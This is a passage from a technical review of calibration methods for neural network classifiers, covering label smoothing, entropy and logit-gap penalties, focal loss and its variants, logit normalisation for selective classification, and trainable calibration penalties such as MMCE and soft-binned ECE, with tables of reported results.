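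For Gaussian data, Beck and colleagues prove that the best direction for the weight vector is the same for every such penalty at every strength above zero. This direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, Σ⁻¹μ, where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the inputs after flipping the sign of those from one class. A linear classifier's accuracy depends only on the weight vector's direction, while its confidence also depends on the vector's length. In their simulations with non-Gaussian data, the direction changed abruptly as soon as the penalty's strength rose above zero and then stayed nearly constant, while the length kept changing. Liu and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, although deep networks are not linear.

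The standard reference on calibration is *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* by Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), which compares networks trained on hard (unsmoothed) labels with networks trained on smoothed labels.

| Task | Network | Strength | ECE, hard labels | ECE, smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.024 |
| ImageNet | Inception-v4 | 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.035 |
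| English–German translation | Transformer | 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.019 |

These reductions are large, but temperature scaling of the hard-label networks gave a lower ECE in all three cases. In translation, smoothing also improved the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, but made NLL worse. The hard-label network had a better NLL at every temperature Müller and colleagues tried.

They also plotted the activations just before the last layer. With hard labels, the examples of a class formed a broad cloud, while smoothed labels pulled them into a tight cluster equally far from the other classes, because the target is the same for every wrong class. Smoothing therefore discards information about which wrong classes an image resembles. For instance, some poodle images lay closer than others to the tench, a fish, when the network was trained with hard labels, but smoothing nearly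 erased these differences.

The loss of information matters in distillation, where a small "student" network learns to match the outputs of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained on hard labels with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) had a test error of 0.67%, and its student reached 0.74%. Replacing dropout with label smoothing lowered the teacher's error to 0.59% but raised the student's to 0.91%. Features learned with label smoothing also transferred less well in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. A linear classifier for CIFAR-10 reached 81.4% accuracy using features from ImageNet networks trained on hard labels, but 74.6% using features from networks trained on smoothed labels.

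### Penalising entropy, logit size and logit gaps

Other methods keep the hard label and penalise confidence directly. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtract the entropy of the prediction from the loss:

loss = CE(label, p) − βH(p), with H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Up to a constant, the confidence penalty −H(p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prediction to the uniform distribution, KL(p‖u). Pereyra and colleagues point out that label smoothing uses the reverse, KL(u‖p). The direction matters most at high confidence, because KL(u‖p) grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero, while KL(p‖u) cannot exceed ln K for K classes, or about 2.3 for ten.

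The gradient of the entropy with respect to logit i is p_i(−log p_i − H), which approaches zero as confidence approaches 1, so the entropy penalty weakens for very confident predictions. With a penalty of weight β, the loss is lowest when the gap g between the correct logit and the others satisfies β p_y g = 1. The same coefficient can limit confidence very differently under the entropy penalty and label smoothing. With ten classes and a coefficient of 0.1, the entropy penalty gives a gap of about 10 and a confidence of 0.9996, while label smoothing gives 4.5 and 0.91. Raising β to 1 reduces the entropy penalty's gap to 2.1 and the confidence to 0.48.

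Pereyra and colleagues chose these coefficients by validation, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for handwritten digits, to improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation (random changes to the training images), test error was 7.04% for a densely connected network with dropout, 6.89% with label smoothing added and 6.77% with the entropy penalty added instead. With augmentation, the entropy penalty did not reduce the error. They also tried applying the penalty only when entropy falls below a threshold. This appeared to speed up training, but the threshold is a second setting to tune.

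A simpler option is to penalise the size of the logit vector. A penalty on the squared length pulls each logit towards zero in proportion to its size. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) proposed this penalty and label smoothing as substitutes for adversarial training that need less compute. But smaller logits do not guarantee better calibration. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) compared several losses on a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. The logit penalty gave good accuracy but the worst calibration, with an ECE of 0.090 against 0.016 for label smoothing.

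Liu and colleagues argue that label smoothing and the entropy penalty share a flaw. Both approximate a penalty on the gaps between the largest logit and all the others, and such a penalty is lowest when every gap is zero and the prediction carries no information. For label smoothing the approximation is close, since KL(u‖p) never differs from the average gap by more than ln K. Their alternative, margin-based label smoothing, penalises a gap only when it exceeds a threshold m:

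loss = CE(label, p) + λ Σ_k max(0, max_j z_j − z_k − m)

When the gap is below the threshold m, training follows ordinary cross-entropy. Above m, the penalty pushes the gap down at a constant rate. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and used m = 6 for CIFAR-10. At a gap of 6, the penalty is stronger than the remaining pull of cross-entropy, so the loss on a single example is lowest at that gap, where confidence is 0.978. The table gives ECE before recalibration. CUB is a set of photographs of bird species.

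| Loss | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CUB, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.068 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.056 |
| Label smoothing | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.052 |
| Gap penalty, m = 0 | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.051 |
| Gap penalty, m above 0 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.028 |

The threshold clearly helps, but the comparison somewhat overstates its benefit. Liu and colleagues tuned m on validation data but took the settings for most of the other methods from earlier papers. The CIFAR-10 result also depends on how predictions are binned. When each bin holds the same number of predictions, the gap penalty's calibration error rises to 0.032, slightly above the entropy penalty's 0.030.

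Label relaxation, which *probly* also includes, similarly changes the target. The loss is zero for any prediction that gives the wrong classes a total probability of at most α. At α = 0.1, training stops increasing the probability of the correct class once it reaches 0.9, but does not reduce a higher probability.

### The cost to selective classification

Selective classification depends on how well confidence ranks correct answers above mistakes, which good average calibration does not guarantee. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained networks that differed only in the strength of label smoothing. They used a ResNet and a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, and a third network on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset where the task is to classify every pixel. They avoided training methods such as mixup, which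 blends pairs of images and their labels, because these also soften the targets.

When the networks had to classify every input, label smoothing could lower the error rate slightly. As a rising confidence threshold left fewer inputs to classify, the smoothed networks soon did worse than those trained with plain cross-entropy, and stronger smoothing widened the gap. To keep the error rate on accepted ImageNet images to at most 1%, the smoothed networks had to reject nearly every image. In one Cityscapes scene, both the smoothed and the unsmoothed network misclassified part of a pavement as road, but only the unsmoothed one gave those pixels low confidence.

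Unfamiliar-looking images made the problem worse. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes, then accepted the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence (9,088 predictions).

| Strength | Errors accepted, ResNet-50 | Of these, sketches | Errors accepted, Vision Transformer | Of these, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 74 | 125 | 35 |
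| 0.1 | 470 | 296 | 260 | 102 |
| 0.2 | 774 | 549 | 357 | 161 |
| 0.3 | 905 | 647 | 548 | 294 |

For the ResNet, the error rate among accepted images rose from 1.8% without smoothing to 5.2% at the common strength of 0.1 and 10% at 0.3. Smoothing was also harmful on CIFAR-100, film reviews and two tabular datasets, although less so on the tabular data.

Xia and colleagues found label smoothing in the training code of widely used ImageNet models such as EfficientNet, Swin and ConvNeXt. The accompanying papers do not always mention it, which means many users may be affected without knowing it. Xia and colleagues suggest that label smoothing partly explains why earlier surveys found some accurate classifiers to be surprisingly bad at selective classification.

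### Why confidence ranks errors less well

The likely cause is visible in the gradient. Subtracting the cross-entropy gradient on logit k from the smoothed gradient leaves

α (y_k − 1/K)

This difference depends on the label but not on the network's output. For the top logit, it is α(1 − 1/K) if the network's top class is correct and −α/K if it is wrong. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, these values are 0.0999 and −0.0001. Training moves against the gradient, so smoothing pushes the top logit down when the prediction is right and very slightly up when it is wrong.

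The same asymmetry appears on average when the labels are uncertain. If a prediction has probability P of being wrong, the average extra gradient on its top logit is α(1 − P − 1/K). For two ten-class predictions with the same confidence and α = 0.1, the extra gradient is 0.089 if the chance of error is 1% and 0.05 if it is 40%. Smoothing therefore lowers the top logit more for the prediction that is less likely to be wrong, which tends to make it look less certain than the other.

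The ideal smoothed prediction, (1 − α)π + α/K, preserves the order of the top probabilities, but a network would reach that ideal only if it fit the true probabilities equally well everywhere. Xia and colleagues argue that real networks fit some inputs much better than others, so predictions with the same confidence can have very different chances of being wrong.

They checked this by comparing correct and incorrect test predictions of similar confidence. In the smoothed networks, the incorrect predictions had larger top logits on average, while in the cross-entropy networks the top logits were nearly the same for both groups. This supports the explanation, but the gradient argument concerns training examples, and the harm appears on new ones. The argument is also less complete for small datasets such as CIFAR-100, where large networks often finish training with almost no errors for the asymmetry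 to affect.

Zhou and colleagues found the same imbalance using a different method. They split the smoothing penalty into two parts, one that shrinks the gaps between the correct logit and lower logits, and one that widens the gaps between the correct logit and higher logits. On ImageNet, a small Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 74.2% without smoothing and 75.9% with it. Accuracy was 76.0% with only the part that shrinks gaps and 73.6% with only the part that widens them.

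Their remedy, MaxSup, replaces the correct logit in the penalty with the largest one:

loss = CE(label, p) + α (z_max − z̄)

The penalty now lowers the top logit by the same amount whether the prediction is right or wrong. Accuracy in that experiment rose to 76.1%, only 0.2 points above ordinary smoothing, but the gain was larger for a 50-layer ResNet (77.7% against 76.9%). MaxSup also avoided most of the loss in transfer to CIFAR-10. Its effect on calibration was mixed. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its ECE was lower than label smoothing's (0.145 against 0.158), but its NLL was higher (1.77 against 1.48).

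The entropy, logit-size and gap penalties also depend only on the network's output, so they treat identical outputs alike whether the prediction is right or wrong, and Xia and colleagues' argument does not directly apply to them. These penalties may still make confidence rankings less reliable. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026) found in *FedLAS* that margin-based smoothing, like ordinary smoothing, made confidence worse at separating familiar images from images of unknown classes.

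### Repairing the ranking after training

Logit normalisation can undo much of the damage without retraining. Cattelan and Silva proposed it in 2024, and Xia and colleagues applied it to their smoothed networks. The method subtracts the average logit from every logit, divides the result by its p-norm, and uses the largest normalised logit as the confidence score:

score = max_k (z_k − z̄) / (Σ_j |z_j − z̄|^p)^(1/p)

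Xia and colleagues used validation data to choose p from the whole numbers 1 to 8. The network's predicted classes stay the same, and only the order in which the system rejects predictions changes.

The method works because softmax confidence depends mainly on the gaps between the largest logits, while the normalised score also depends on how large those logits are. Suppose a network outputs 1,000 logits per prediction. The top two are 10 and 8 for one prediction and 12 and 10 for another, and the rest are zero. The softmax confidences are 0.85 and 0.88, so the second prediction ranks as safer. With p = 5, the normalised scores are 0.945 and 0.935, which reverses the order. This reversal usually helps in a network trained with label smoothing, because among predictions with similar confidence, those with higher top logits are more often wrong.

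After normalisation, the smoothed networks performed about as well at selective classification as the cross-entropy ones, and they kept any gain in accuracy. Normalisation made little difference to the cross-entropy networks, whose top logits add little information about errors once the confidence is known. In one street scene, normalisation failed to lower the high confidence of a large misclassified region in either the smoothed or the unsmoothed network. Still, it is an easy correction to try when using a smoothed network to decide when to abstain.

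### Adaptive smoothing

Recent variants adjust the strength of label smoothing during training. *CaliMatch* (2025) sets it from the network's accuracy at each level of confidence. The method is for semi-supervised learning, in which a network assigns labels to unlabelled data and learns from them. Recalibrating after training would be too late, because overconfident labels would already have affected what the network learned.

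Bahavan and colleagues set the smoothing strength separately for each example, between zero and twice the usual value. Their method compares the total size of the features entering the last layer with a running average. A small additional network determines whether larger features bring more smoothing or less, so the method can respond to underconfidence as well as overconfidence. Compared with ordinary label smoothing, it lowered the ECE of a 50-layer ResNet from 0.036 to 0.013 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.054 to 0.043 on CIFAR-100, but raised that of a 101-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 0.061 to 0.075. Plain cross-entropy with temperature scaling had an ECE of about 0.03 on CIFAR-100, lower than every training method they compared.

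Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Selective Learning* that smoothing and entropy penalties apply the same pressure to easy and hard examples, which can leave a network underconfident on the easy ones and overconfident on the hard ones. They assume that some fraction of the training set is too hard for the network, and their method raises the entropy of predictions only on those examples. If it identifies the hard examples correctly, it should also help with selective classification, because it lowers confidence mainly where errors are likely.

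## Focal loss and other losses weighted by confidence

Focal loss also holds confidence down, but it keeps the hard label and changes how much each example counts. It multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes surer of the correct class:

loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p

Here p is the probability of the correct class, and γ sets how fast the factor shrinks. At γ = 0 the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

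*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced focal loss for a problem unrelated to calibration. Some object detectors classify about 100,000 candidate locations per image, and background locations can outnumber objects by 1,000 to 1. Most background locations are easy to classify, but there are so many that their small losses add up to far more than the losses from the few objects. Weighting each class separately corrects the imbalance but doesn't distinguish easy examples from hard ones. With focal loss at γ = 2, the value that worked best in the paper's experiments, an example at p = 0.9 keeps a hundredth of its cross-entropy loss, while an example at p = 0.5 or below keeps at least a quarter.

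### The gradient compared with cross-entropy

The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to p is −1/p. Dividing the derivative of focal loss by this gives the ratio

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

The gradient on the logits is therefore g(p) times that of cross-entropy.

| p | g at γ = 1 | g at γ = 3 | g at γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.29 | 1.35 |
| 0.3 | 1.06 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
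| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.004 | 0.00006 |

Focal loss gives slightly larger updates than cross-entropy to examples whose correct class has a low predicted probability p, and almost none to confident ones. Near p = 1, its gradient is about (1 + γ)(1 − p)^γ times the cross-entropy gradient. Unlike with label smoothing, the gradient never changes sign, so the logits can still grow without limit once the network fits its training set, but they grow more slowly than under cross-entropy. If gradient descent acted directly on the logit gap of a two-class example, the gap would grow like the logarithm of training time under cross-entropy. Under focal loss it would be about 1/(γ + 1) times as large, or a quarter as large at γ = 3.

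### What focal loss estimates

Focal loss is not proper. Suppose a class has a true probability of 0.8 in a two-class problem and γ is 2. The expected focal loss is 0.213 if the model predicts 0.8, but it reaches its minimum of 0.130 if the model predicts 0.63. The prediction that minimizes the expected loss is 0.69 at γ = 1 and 0.59 at γ = 3.

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that the predicted probabilities that minimise expected focal loss, though distorted, rank the classes in the order of their true probabilities. With unlimited data, focal loss therefore does not reduce accuracy.

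They also show how to undo the distortion. Let q_k be the minimising prediction for class k and π_k the true probability. At the minimum, π_k g(q_k)/q_k has the same value for every class, so

π_k = [q_k / g(q_k)] / Σ_j [q_j / g(q_j)]

In the example, q/g(q) is 1.75 for the likelier class and 0.44 for the other, and dividing 1.75 by their sum recovers 0.80. The formula needs no held-out data because γ is already known.

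The prediction that minimises focal loss is underconfident whenever its top probability is strictly between 0.5 and 1. With many classes and very low confidence, it can be overconfident. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found such cases with as few as five classes, though only for γ of 0.03 or less.

### Better calibration from an improper loss

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) reported in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* that focal loss greatly reduced calibration error. They trained four kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, one on Tiny-ImageNet, and two text classifiers, one for newsgroup posts and one for the sentiment of film reviews. Besides fixed values of γ, they tried a schedule that uses γ = 5 when p is below 0.2 and γ = 3 above that. They chose these values so that g(p) would fall below 1 once p passed roughly 0.2 to 0.25. The table gives ECE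 before recalibration, with a label smoothing strength of 0.05.

| Dataset | Network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal, γ = 3 | Focal, schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.044 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 0.175 | 0.078 | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.191 | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.153 | 0.152 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
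| Newsgroup posts | Convolutional network | 0.179 | 0.048 | 0.087 | 0.069 |
| Film reviews | Tree-LSTM | 0.074 | 0.048 | 0.161 | 0.092 |

The image results made focal loss a standard baseline in later work on calibration. Focal loss raised error on the image datasets by about half a percentage point at most and often lowered it. It did less well on text. With γ = 3, error on newsgroup posts rose from 26.7% to 29.3%, and on film reviews focal loss had a higher ECE than cross-entropy. On images, temperature scaling closed most of the calibration gap between cross-entropy and focal loss, lowering cross-entropy's ECE on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50 from 0.175 to 0.034.

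Mukhoti and colleagues explained the improvement in two ways. One is an inequality. For γ of at least 1, (1 − p)^γ is never less than 1 − γp, and it follows that

focal loss ≥ −log p − γH

where H is the entropy of the prediction. Focal loss is therefore an upper bound on cross-entropy with an entropy penalty of strength γ. The bound is very loose, though. For a two-class prediction of 0.5 at γ = 3, focal loss is 0.087 and the right-hand side is −1.39. As Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out, the inequality also gives no hint that focal loss can produce overconfidence.

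Their other explanation is based on g(p). It predicts that focal loss should enlarge the weights faster than cross-entropy early in training, when p is low, and more slowly later. They found this pattern in the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, where the weights were larger under focal loss at first, but the order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, as the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated.

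### A proper loss with an extra layer

In *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, Komisarenko and Kull (2024) prove that focal loss equals a proper loss applied after a fixed map, which is the formula above that recovers the true probabilities. Training with focal loss is therefore the same as adding the map to the network as a final layer, training the result with a proper loss, and removing the layer before use. *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* (2026) similarly cites a proof by Bao and Charoenphakdee that focal loss is a variant of a proper scoring rule.

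The map usually raises confidence. For two classes it is very close to temperature scaling, with

1/T ≈ 0.95γ + 0.85

At γ = 2 this gives T = 0.36, which turns a prediction of 0.63 into 0.81, close to the exact answer of 0.80. The fit is poor near γ = 0, where T should be 1. The map can lower the top probability, although Komisarenko and Kull state that it never does. For example, with 1,000 classes and γ = 1, it lowers a top probability of 0.01 to 0.0097 when the rest is spread evenly. These are the overconfident cases that Charoenphakdee and colleagues identified, and they hardly matter in practice.

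With the extra layer in place, the network should be calibrated on the training data and overconfident on new data, like any other network trained with a proper loss. Removing the layer lowers its confidence on both, which makes it underconfident on the training data and roughly cancels its overconfidence on new data. Komisarenko and Kull report that cross-entropy networks typically need a temperature of 2 to 2.5 after training, and that the layer acts like a temperature of 0.4 to 0.5 for common values of γ, so the product is about 1.

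### Testing the account

If focal loss improves calibration because two errors cancel, the best γ should depend on how much the network overfits. Charoenphakdee and colleagues varied network depth and training set size, with ten runs per setting. On CIFAR-10, the γ with the lowest ECE was 0 for an 8-layer ResNet, 1 for a 20-layer one and 2 for a 110-layer one. When they cut the training set of the 110-layer network to a tenth, the best γ rose to 3. On SVHN, which has more training images, cross-entropy was better calibrated than focal loss, and applying the recovery formula removed much of the extra calibration error. On CIFAR-10, the same formula made calibration worse because it restored the overconfidence that focal loss had offset. Focal loss did worse than cross-entropy on most of 30 further datasets.

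The same study also combined focal loss with label smoothing at a strength of 0.1. Smoothing had already removed the overconfidence, and raising γ only increased ECE.

Raising γ should also lower the temperature T that a network needs after training. Komisarenko and Kull trained a ResNet-50 five times in each setting and fitted T by minimising NLL on validation data. A fitted T below 1 means the network was underconfident.

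| γ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The effect is in the predicted direction on every dataset, but it is weaker than the two-class formula suggests. At γ = 3 that formula implies a reduction by a factor of 3.7, while the measured factors are 2.1, 1.5 and 1.4. The effect also weakens with more classes in Komisarenko and Kull's fits, where the matching temperature at γ = 3 rises from 0.27 with two classes to 0.35 with three and 0.44 with four. With more than two classes, temperature scaling also matches the map less closely, and the probabilities differ by up to 0.08 at high γ. The product of about 1 is therefore a rough guide.

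High values of γ also reduce accuracy. Mukhoti and colleagues expected training to fail at γ of 7 or more, because the gradient nearly vanishes while predictions are still uncertain. Komisarenko and Kull's networks did train at γ = 7, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.0% to 93.1%.

The account also implies that focal loss should worsen calibration when there is little overconfidence to offset. For example, the film-review classifier trained at γ = 3 was badly underconfident, with an ECE of 0.161 and a best temperature of 0.5. ImageNet is a stronger example. *AdaFocal* (Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley, 2022) reports an ECE of 0.029 for a ResNet-50 trained there with cross-entropy and 0.168 for one trained with focal loss using Mukhoti and colleagues' schedule. Two other networks gave similar results. The ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy was already slightly underconfident, with a best temperature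 of 0.88, and focal loss lowered confidence further.

This evidence supports the account well. It also means that a value of γ that works on CIFAR-100 can't be assumed to work on another dataset. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) reports that focal loss is similarly unreliable with newer architectures, and that on one version of CIFAR-100 it gave worse calibration than the uncorrected baseline.

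### Choosing γ from validation data

A single γ can be too high for some predictions and too low for others. Ghosh and colleagues saw this in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, where the least confident predictions needed a γ of 4 or 5 while 3 was better for those in the middle. Their method, AdaFocal, sorts validation predictions into 15 bins by confidence and gives each bin its own γ. After every epoch it applies the update

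new γ = old γ · exp(average confidence − accuracy)

with both quantities measured on the bin's validation examples. Training examples whose p falls in that bin then use the new value. If a bin has an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, its γ grows by about 11% per epoch until the gap closes. A cap of 20 stops it from growing without limit. If γ falls below 0.2, the method switches to inverse focal loss, which gives confident examples extra weight.

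On CIFAR-10, γ settled near 20 in the low bins and near 1 in the high bins. On ImageNet, every bin but the highest switched to inverse focal loss, and ECE fell to 0.019. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.014, versus 0.056 for the fixed schedule.

Komisarenko and Kull could not reproduce the CIFAR-100 result, even after corresponding with Ghosh and colleagues. Their AdaFocal networks were still overconfident, with a best temperature of about 1.5, and after temperature scaling their ECE was 0.030, the same as with cross-entropy. Komisarenko and Kull suspect the cause is a small difference in settings such as weight decay. AdaFocal uses validation labels throughout training, so it is fairer to compare it with cross-entropy plus a fitted temperature, which had a lower ECE than AdaFocal on ImageNet (0.015).

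### Using more of the prediction

Focal loss ignores how the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. If p is 0.5, the loss is the same whether one rival has 0.49 or nine rivals share the rest. Tao, Dong and Xu (2023), in *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration*, add a second probability to the weight:

loss = −(1 − p + r)^γ log p

where r is the largest probability below p. At γ = 5, the weight is 0.95 with the close rival and 0.05 with nine equal ones. A network can therefore reduce the loss by widening the gap to the runner-up, which is meant to counter the underconfidence of ordinary focal loss. When the prediction is wrong, however, r belongs to a class ranked below the correct one, so the weight takes no account of the class that beat it.

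Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration*, identify another flaw. At γ = 3, the ratio g(p) peaks at 1.29 when p is about 0.09 and falls back towards 1 as p approaches zero, so the hardest examples get less extra weight than moderately hard ones. This is because the weight depends on p and so contributes to the derivative. They treat the weight as a constant when computing the gradient, so that it multiplies the cross-entropy gradient exactly. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, this change alone lowered the ECE of scheduled focal loss from 0.013 to 0.009.

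They also replace the weight with a generalised Brier score, which uses the probabilities of all classes. In a simulation with known true probabilities, this score correlated more closely with the network's actual error (0.66) than the dual focal weight (0.64) or the focal weight (0.55) did.

The table compares ECE before recalibration. The 2023 figures come from single runs, and the other columns are averages over three runs by Lin, Tao and colleagues.

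| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Focal, schedule | Dual focal, 2023 | Dual focal, 2025 | Brier-weighted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.044 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.015 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.181 | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 0.148 | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.055 | 0.025 |
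| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.149 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.046 |

Dual focal loss did much worse in the 2025 runs, although the two teams share three members. It performed worse than the older schedule on Wide-ResNet and Tiny-ImageNet. The Brier-weighted gradient had the best result of the 2025 columns in four rows, but it also performed worse than the schedule on Tiny-ImageNet.

Lin, Tao and colleagues argue that their method, unlike focal loss, has its optimum at the true probabilities. Their proof computes the weight from the true probabilities, but in training the weight depends on each example's label. In the two-class example, where the likelier class has a true probability of 0.8 and a predicted probability of p, the standard Brier weight is proportional to (1 − p)² when the label is the likelier class and to p² when it is the other class. The average update is then zero at p =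 0.61 instead of the true 0.8. More generally, if p is the predicted probability of the label, a two-class weight of (1 − p)^γ that is held constant in the gradient leads to predictions that temperature scaling with T = 1/(γ + 1) would correct exactly.

So this method also relies on underconfidence to offset overfitting, and its results are sensitive to the strength of the weighting. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, an exponent of 4 gave an ECE of 0.011, but exponents of 3 and 5 both gave 0.028, and an exponent of 8 gave 0.093.

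## Penalties that target calibration error directly

Label smoothing and focal loss lower a network's confidence by an amount that depends on α or γ, which may be more or less than its overfitting requires. A more direct approach is to estimate the calibration error during training and add it to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · (calibration error on the current batch)

ECE, the obvious estimate to use, gives gradient descent little guidance. A very small change to the weights usually changes neither which bin each prediction falls in nor whether it is correct. The gradient therefore reflects only the average confidence within each bin and does not account for the jumps in ECE when a prediction crosses a bin boundary. Suppose the bins are 0.1 wide and a batch contains a wrong prediction at confidence 0.79 and a correct one at 0.81. ECE is 0.49. If the confidence of the wrong prediction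 rises to 0.801, both fall in the same bin, their errors partly cancel, and ECE drops to 0.31.

Batches also have too few examples for the number of bins. A batch of 128 spread evenly over 20 bins puts about six examples in each, so the measured gaps between confidence and accuracy are very noisy.

### Comparing predictions in pairs

In 2018, Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues, in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*, avoided bins by comparing predictions in pairs. Their penalty, maximum mean calibration error (MMCE), is the square root of

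MMCE² = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j (r_i − c_i)(r_j − c_j) k(c_i, c_j)

Here c_i is the confidence of prediction i, and r_i is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The kernel k(c_i, c_j) = exp(−|c_i − c_j|/0.4) gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence. Two overconfident predictions raise the penalty, while an overconfident and an underconfident one partly cancel. MMCE is closely related to the smooth calibration error described earlier, since both measure how strongly a function of confidence can correlate with the errors. With unlimited data, MMCE is zero only if the network's confidence is calibrated, and Kumar and colleagues found that batches of about 100 examples were enough to estimate it. Marx, Zalouk and Ermon later extended kernel measures to regression in *Calibration by Distribution Matching* (2023).

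Models get few training examples wrong, so Kumar and colleagues also tried a version of the penalty that gives the right and wrong predictions in each batch equal total weight. The table shows ECE on the test set.

| Dataset | Network | Cross-entropy | MMCE | Weighted MMCE | Cross-entropy, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.043 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 0.150 | 0.104 | 0.089 | 0.025 |
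| Newsgroup posts | Convolutional network | 0.165 | 0.158 | 0.065 | 0.158 |
| Film reviews | Attention network | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

The weighted version clearly works better, but it no longer measures calibration. If every prediction in a batch has the same confidence c and at least one is wrong, the weighted penalty is |1 − 2c|, which is zero at c = 0.5 whatever the accuracy. Much of the weighted version's benefit therefore probably comes from offsetting errors, as with focal loss.

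MMCE does have one advantage over temperature scaling that ECE doesn't measure, which is that it keeps more of the high-confidence predictions. With a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, 89% of the cross-entropy network's test predictions had a confidence above 0.99, but only 97.7% of those were correct. Temperature scaling cut the share of such predictions to 40%, while weighted MMCE cut it only to 72%. In both cases, more than 99.5% of the remaining high-confidence predictions were correct.

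### Soft bins and soft certainty

Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, kept the bins in their 2021 work but let each prediction belong partly to several of them. If bin j has centre ξ_j, it receives this share of a prediction with confidence c:

u_j(c) = exp(−(c − ξ_j)²/T) / Σ_m exp(−(c − ξ_m)²/T)

The setting T controls how soft the bins are. With 15 bins and T = 0.01, a prediction at confidence 0.82 puts 37% of its weight in the nearest bin and 28% and 20% in the next two. At T = 0.0001, nearly all its weight is in the nearest bin. The accuracy A_j of a bin is now a weighted average, and the penalty compares each confidence with the accuracy of the bins it belongs to:

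SB-ECE = [(1/n) Σ_i Σ_j u_j(c_i) |A_j − c_i|^p]^(1/p)

Hard bins can still be useful for training. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) tested hard and soft bins on networks that outline structures in medical scans. The paper reports that hard bins improved calibration while preserving segmentation accuracy. Soft bins lowered calibration error by 33% on average but also reduced segmentation accuracy by 0.7 points. Noise from sparse bins is probably less of a problem in this setting because a scan contains many voxels, each with its own prediction.

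Soft bins still treat each answer as either right or wrong. *Meta-Calibration* (2021) also makes accuracy differentiable by using smooth functions to estimate the rank of the correct class. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), this approximates ECE better and gives better calibrated networks.

Karandikar and colleagues also adapted a penalty that Krishnan and Tickoo had proposed in 2020, which encourages a network to be certain when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong:

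AvUC = log(1 + (n_AU + n_IC) / (n_AC + n_IU))

The letters stand for accurate (A) or inaccurate (I) and certain (C) or uncertain (U), so n_IC counts predictions that are wrong but certain. In the original penalty, an entropy threshold separated certain from uncertain predictions, and each prediction's weight depended on its confidence. A network could therefore lower n_IC by becoming even more confident in its mistakes. Karandikar and colleagues removed these confidence weights and replaced the threshold κ with a smooth function of the entropy h, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

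t(h) = 1 / (1 + [κ(1 − h) / (h(1 − κ))]^(1/T))

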